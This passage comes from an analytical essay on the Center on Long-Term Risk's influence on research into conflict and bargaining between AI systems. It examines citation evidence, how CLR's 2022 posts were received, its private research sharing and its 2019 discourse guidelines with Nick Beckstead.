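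If CLR had never existed, Anthropic's customers would still have had agents that interfered with each other in shared projects, and OpenAI would still have had its incident. People might have given less thought to threats and commitments, which are harder to observe in current products.

### What citations can and cannot show

One way to look for CLR's influence is to check who wrote the mainstream documents and whom they cite, and the funding call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners gives the strongest result. The call cites three recent papers as its inspiration, including *Distributional AGI Safety* and Hammond's report, and lists 13 earlier works on which these build. Three of the 13 seem to have authors with a CLR link: Clifton (2020), Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld (2023), and Chan and colleagues (2025), presumably Alan Chan. Five of the 13 date from before 2020,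 the oldest from 1986.

CAIF helped write the call, and Hammond, a former CLR fellow, leads CAIF's research, so these citations are partly a case of his employer citing other people from CLR's circle. Still, DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA put their names to a document that lists conflict as a danger and cites Clifton. Without CAIF, they might have launched a similar call that mentioned only collusion and security.

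Citations of Hammond's report are weaker evidence, because the report covers so much that people can cite it without any interest in threats or bargaining. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper about detecting collusion among AI agents, lists the report in its references. The entry names ten of the report's 44 authors, four of whom have worked or trained at CLR (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and Euan McLean). A search for CLR names would therefore return the paper, even though it is about a different problem. Tomašev and colleagues likewise cite the report where they mention collusion and coordination failures.

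The method also misses influence that leaves no written record, such as influence through private conversations. It can overstate influence too. Dafoe's name is on the 2025 DeepMind paper, but the paper leaves out most of the subject he had worked on with CLR.

Whether a paper cites someone from CLR is only weak evidence of whether CLR influenced it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that authors who got an idea from CLR would cite someone from CLR 50% of the time, and that authors who got it elsewhere would do so 20% of the time, because the work is a standard reference. If the two origins initially seem equally likely, finding a citation raises the probability of CLR influence from 50% to 71%, and finding none lowers it to 38%. Several citations from authors who know each other don't add much, since they may have copied the reference from the same report.

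### The reception of CLR's own argument

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) made its most direct appeal to alignment researchers in 2022, when Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni published a series of posts on when technical work to reduce conflict makes a difference. The series appeared on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where much of its intended audience would see it. In its review of the year, CLR wrote that the series "didn't get much engagement", although outside researchers had given some positive feedback on drafts.

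CLR's work on other subjects did attract readers. Tristan Cook's model of expanding alien civilizations, published the same year, drew considerable engagement on LessWrong and the EA Forum. S. Jay Olson, a researcher on extraterrestrial civilizations, cited it and called it "fascinating and complete". The lack of interest in the conflict series therefore can't be due only to CLR being obscure or cautious.

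The subject itself may have been the obstacle, because few AI systems acted for their users in 2022 and readers had to imagine several steps of progress before conflict between such systems became a practical problem. The series also asked when separate work on conflict would be useful, and a busy alignment researcher could reasonably decide to wait for a clearer answer.

Two comments in the same review suggest how people in neighboring organizations saw CLR. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad that someone was doing CLR's job and thought it had occasionally made small amounts of visible progress. He would have praised it more if it had spent less effort on what he considered "obvious dead-ends". Lukas Finnveden of Open Philanthropy thought CLR focused on the most important areas for reducing future suffering, and said he had learned a lot from its research.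 CLR chose these comments to appeal to donors, so they probably overstate its general reputation.

CLR had little other evidence to go on. A year earlier it had admitted that it lacked systematic evaluation of its research, especially by outside experts. It had planned to fix this in 2021 but did not have enough staff, and it thought its unusual priorities made evaluation difficult.

### Private research and the guidelines with Nick Beckstead

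A defender of CLR could reply that public engagement is the wrong measure, because the organization often shares its work privately to avoid drawing attention to s-risks. CLR has not published a full account of why that attention would be dangerous, but its work suggests that a widely read description of the worst possible outcomes could help someone make threats, since the most effective threat is the one the victim fears most.

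In 2022 CLR privately sent internal documents to individual researchers for whom they were relevant, and it had useful conversations with people at Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2021 it had developed game-theoretic models, partly to explain conflict to people at AI laboratories, and it reported "some fruitful conversations" as a result. It did not name the people or say what they did differently afterwards.

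The reply explains less than it first seems to, because at least in 2022, ordinary delays kept a lot of CLR's research from its audience, in addition to any caution about s-risks. CLR said it had not shared a significant majority of that year's conflict research with its target audiences, even privately. Much of this was unfinished work on possible remedies and on testing language models, which it intended to share or publish later. Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo also had many ideas they had not yet written up, and CLR admitted it had been less successful at reaching readers than it would have liked.

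Out of caution, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also worked with Nick Beckstead, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, to agree on guidelines around the middle of 2019 for discussing astronomical stakes, meaning the enormous amounts of good or bad that the long-term future could contain. There were two sets of guidelines, and CLR summarizes both.

Beckstead's guidelines recommended that the wider community of people who prioritize the long-term future highlight beliefs and priorities important to people concerned about s-risks. CLR's guidelines recommended that people concerned about s-risks discuss pessimistic views of the future with nuance, consider whether to emphasize uncertainty and cooperation between people with different values, focus on practical questions where possible, and anticipate how others might misunderstand or misrepresent what they said.

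The arrangement makes sense as a bargain. People who expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness might appear to welcome human extinction, which would alarm those working to prevent it. There is a similar risk in describing only a wonderful future, since this might seem to dismiss the chance of a terrible one. If both sides take more care to avoid these impressions, they can keep working together on AI without first settling their disagreement about ethics.

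CLR had planned a review of the guidelines' costs and benefits for the end of 2020 but postponed it. After talking to Open Philanthropy staff in 2021, CLR extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022 and planned a more thorough review.

How two AI systems can avoid a damaging fight is the kind of practical question the guidelines favored, so the guidelines can't explain why AI companies were slow to study bargaining. CLR itself published a research agenda, a technical paper and a series of posts on the subject while the guidelines were in force.

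The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since tried a more direct approach to the companies. It says that in 2025 it began drafting policies that would make future AI systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, and that it planned to turn them into concrete requests in 2026. It was also studying when AI systems would fail to adopt such improvements on their own, and how promoting them could backfire.
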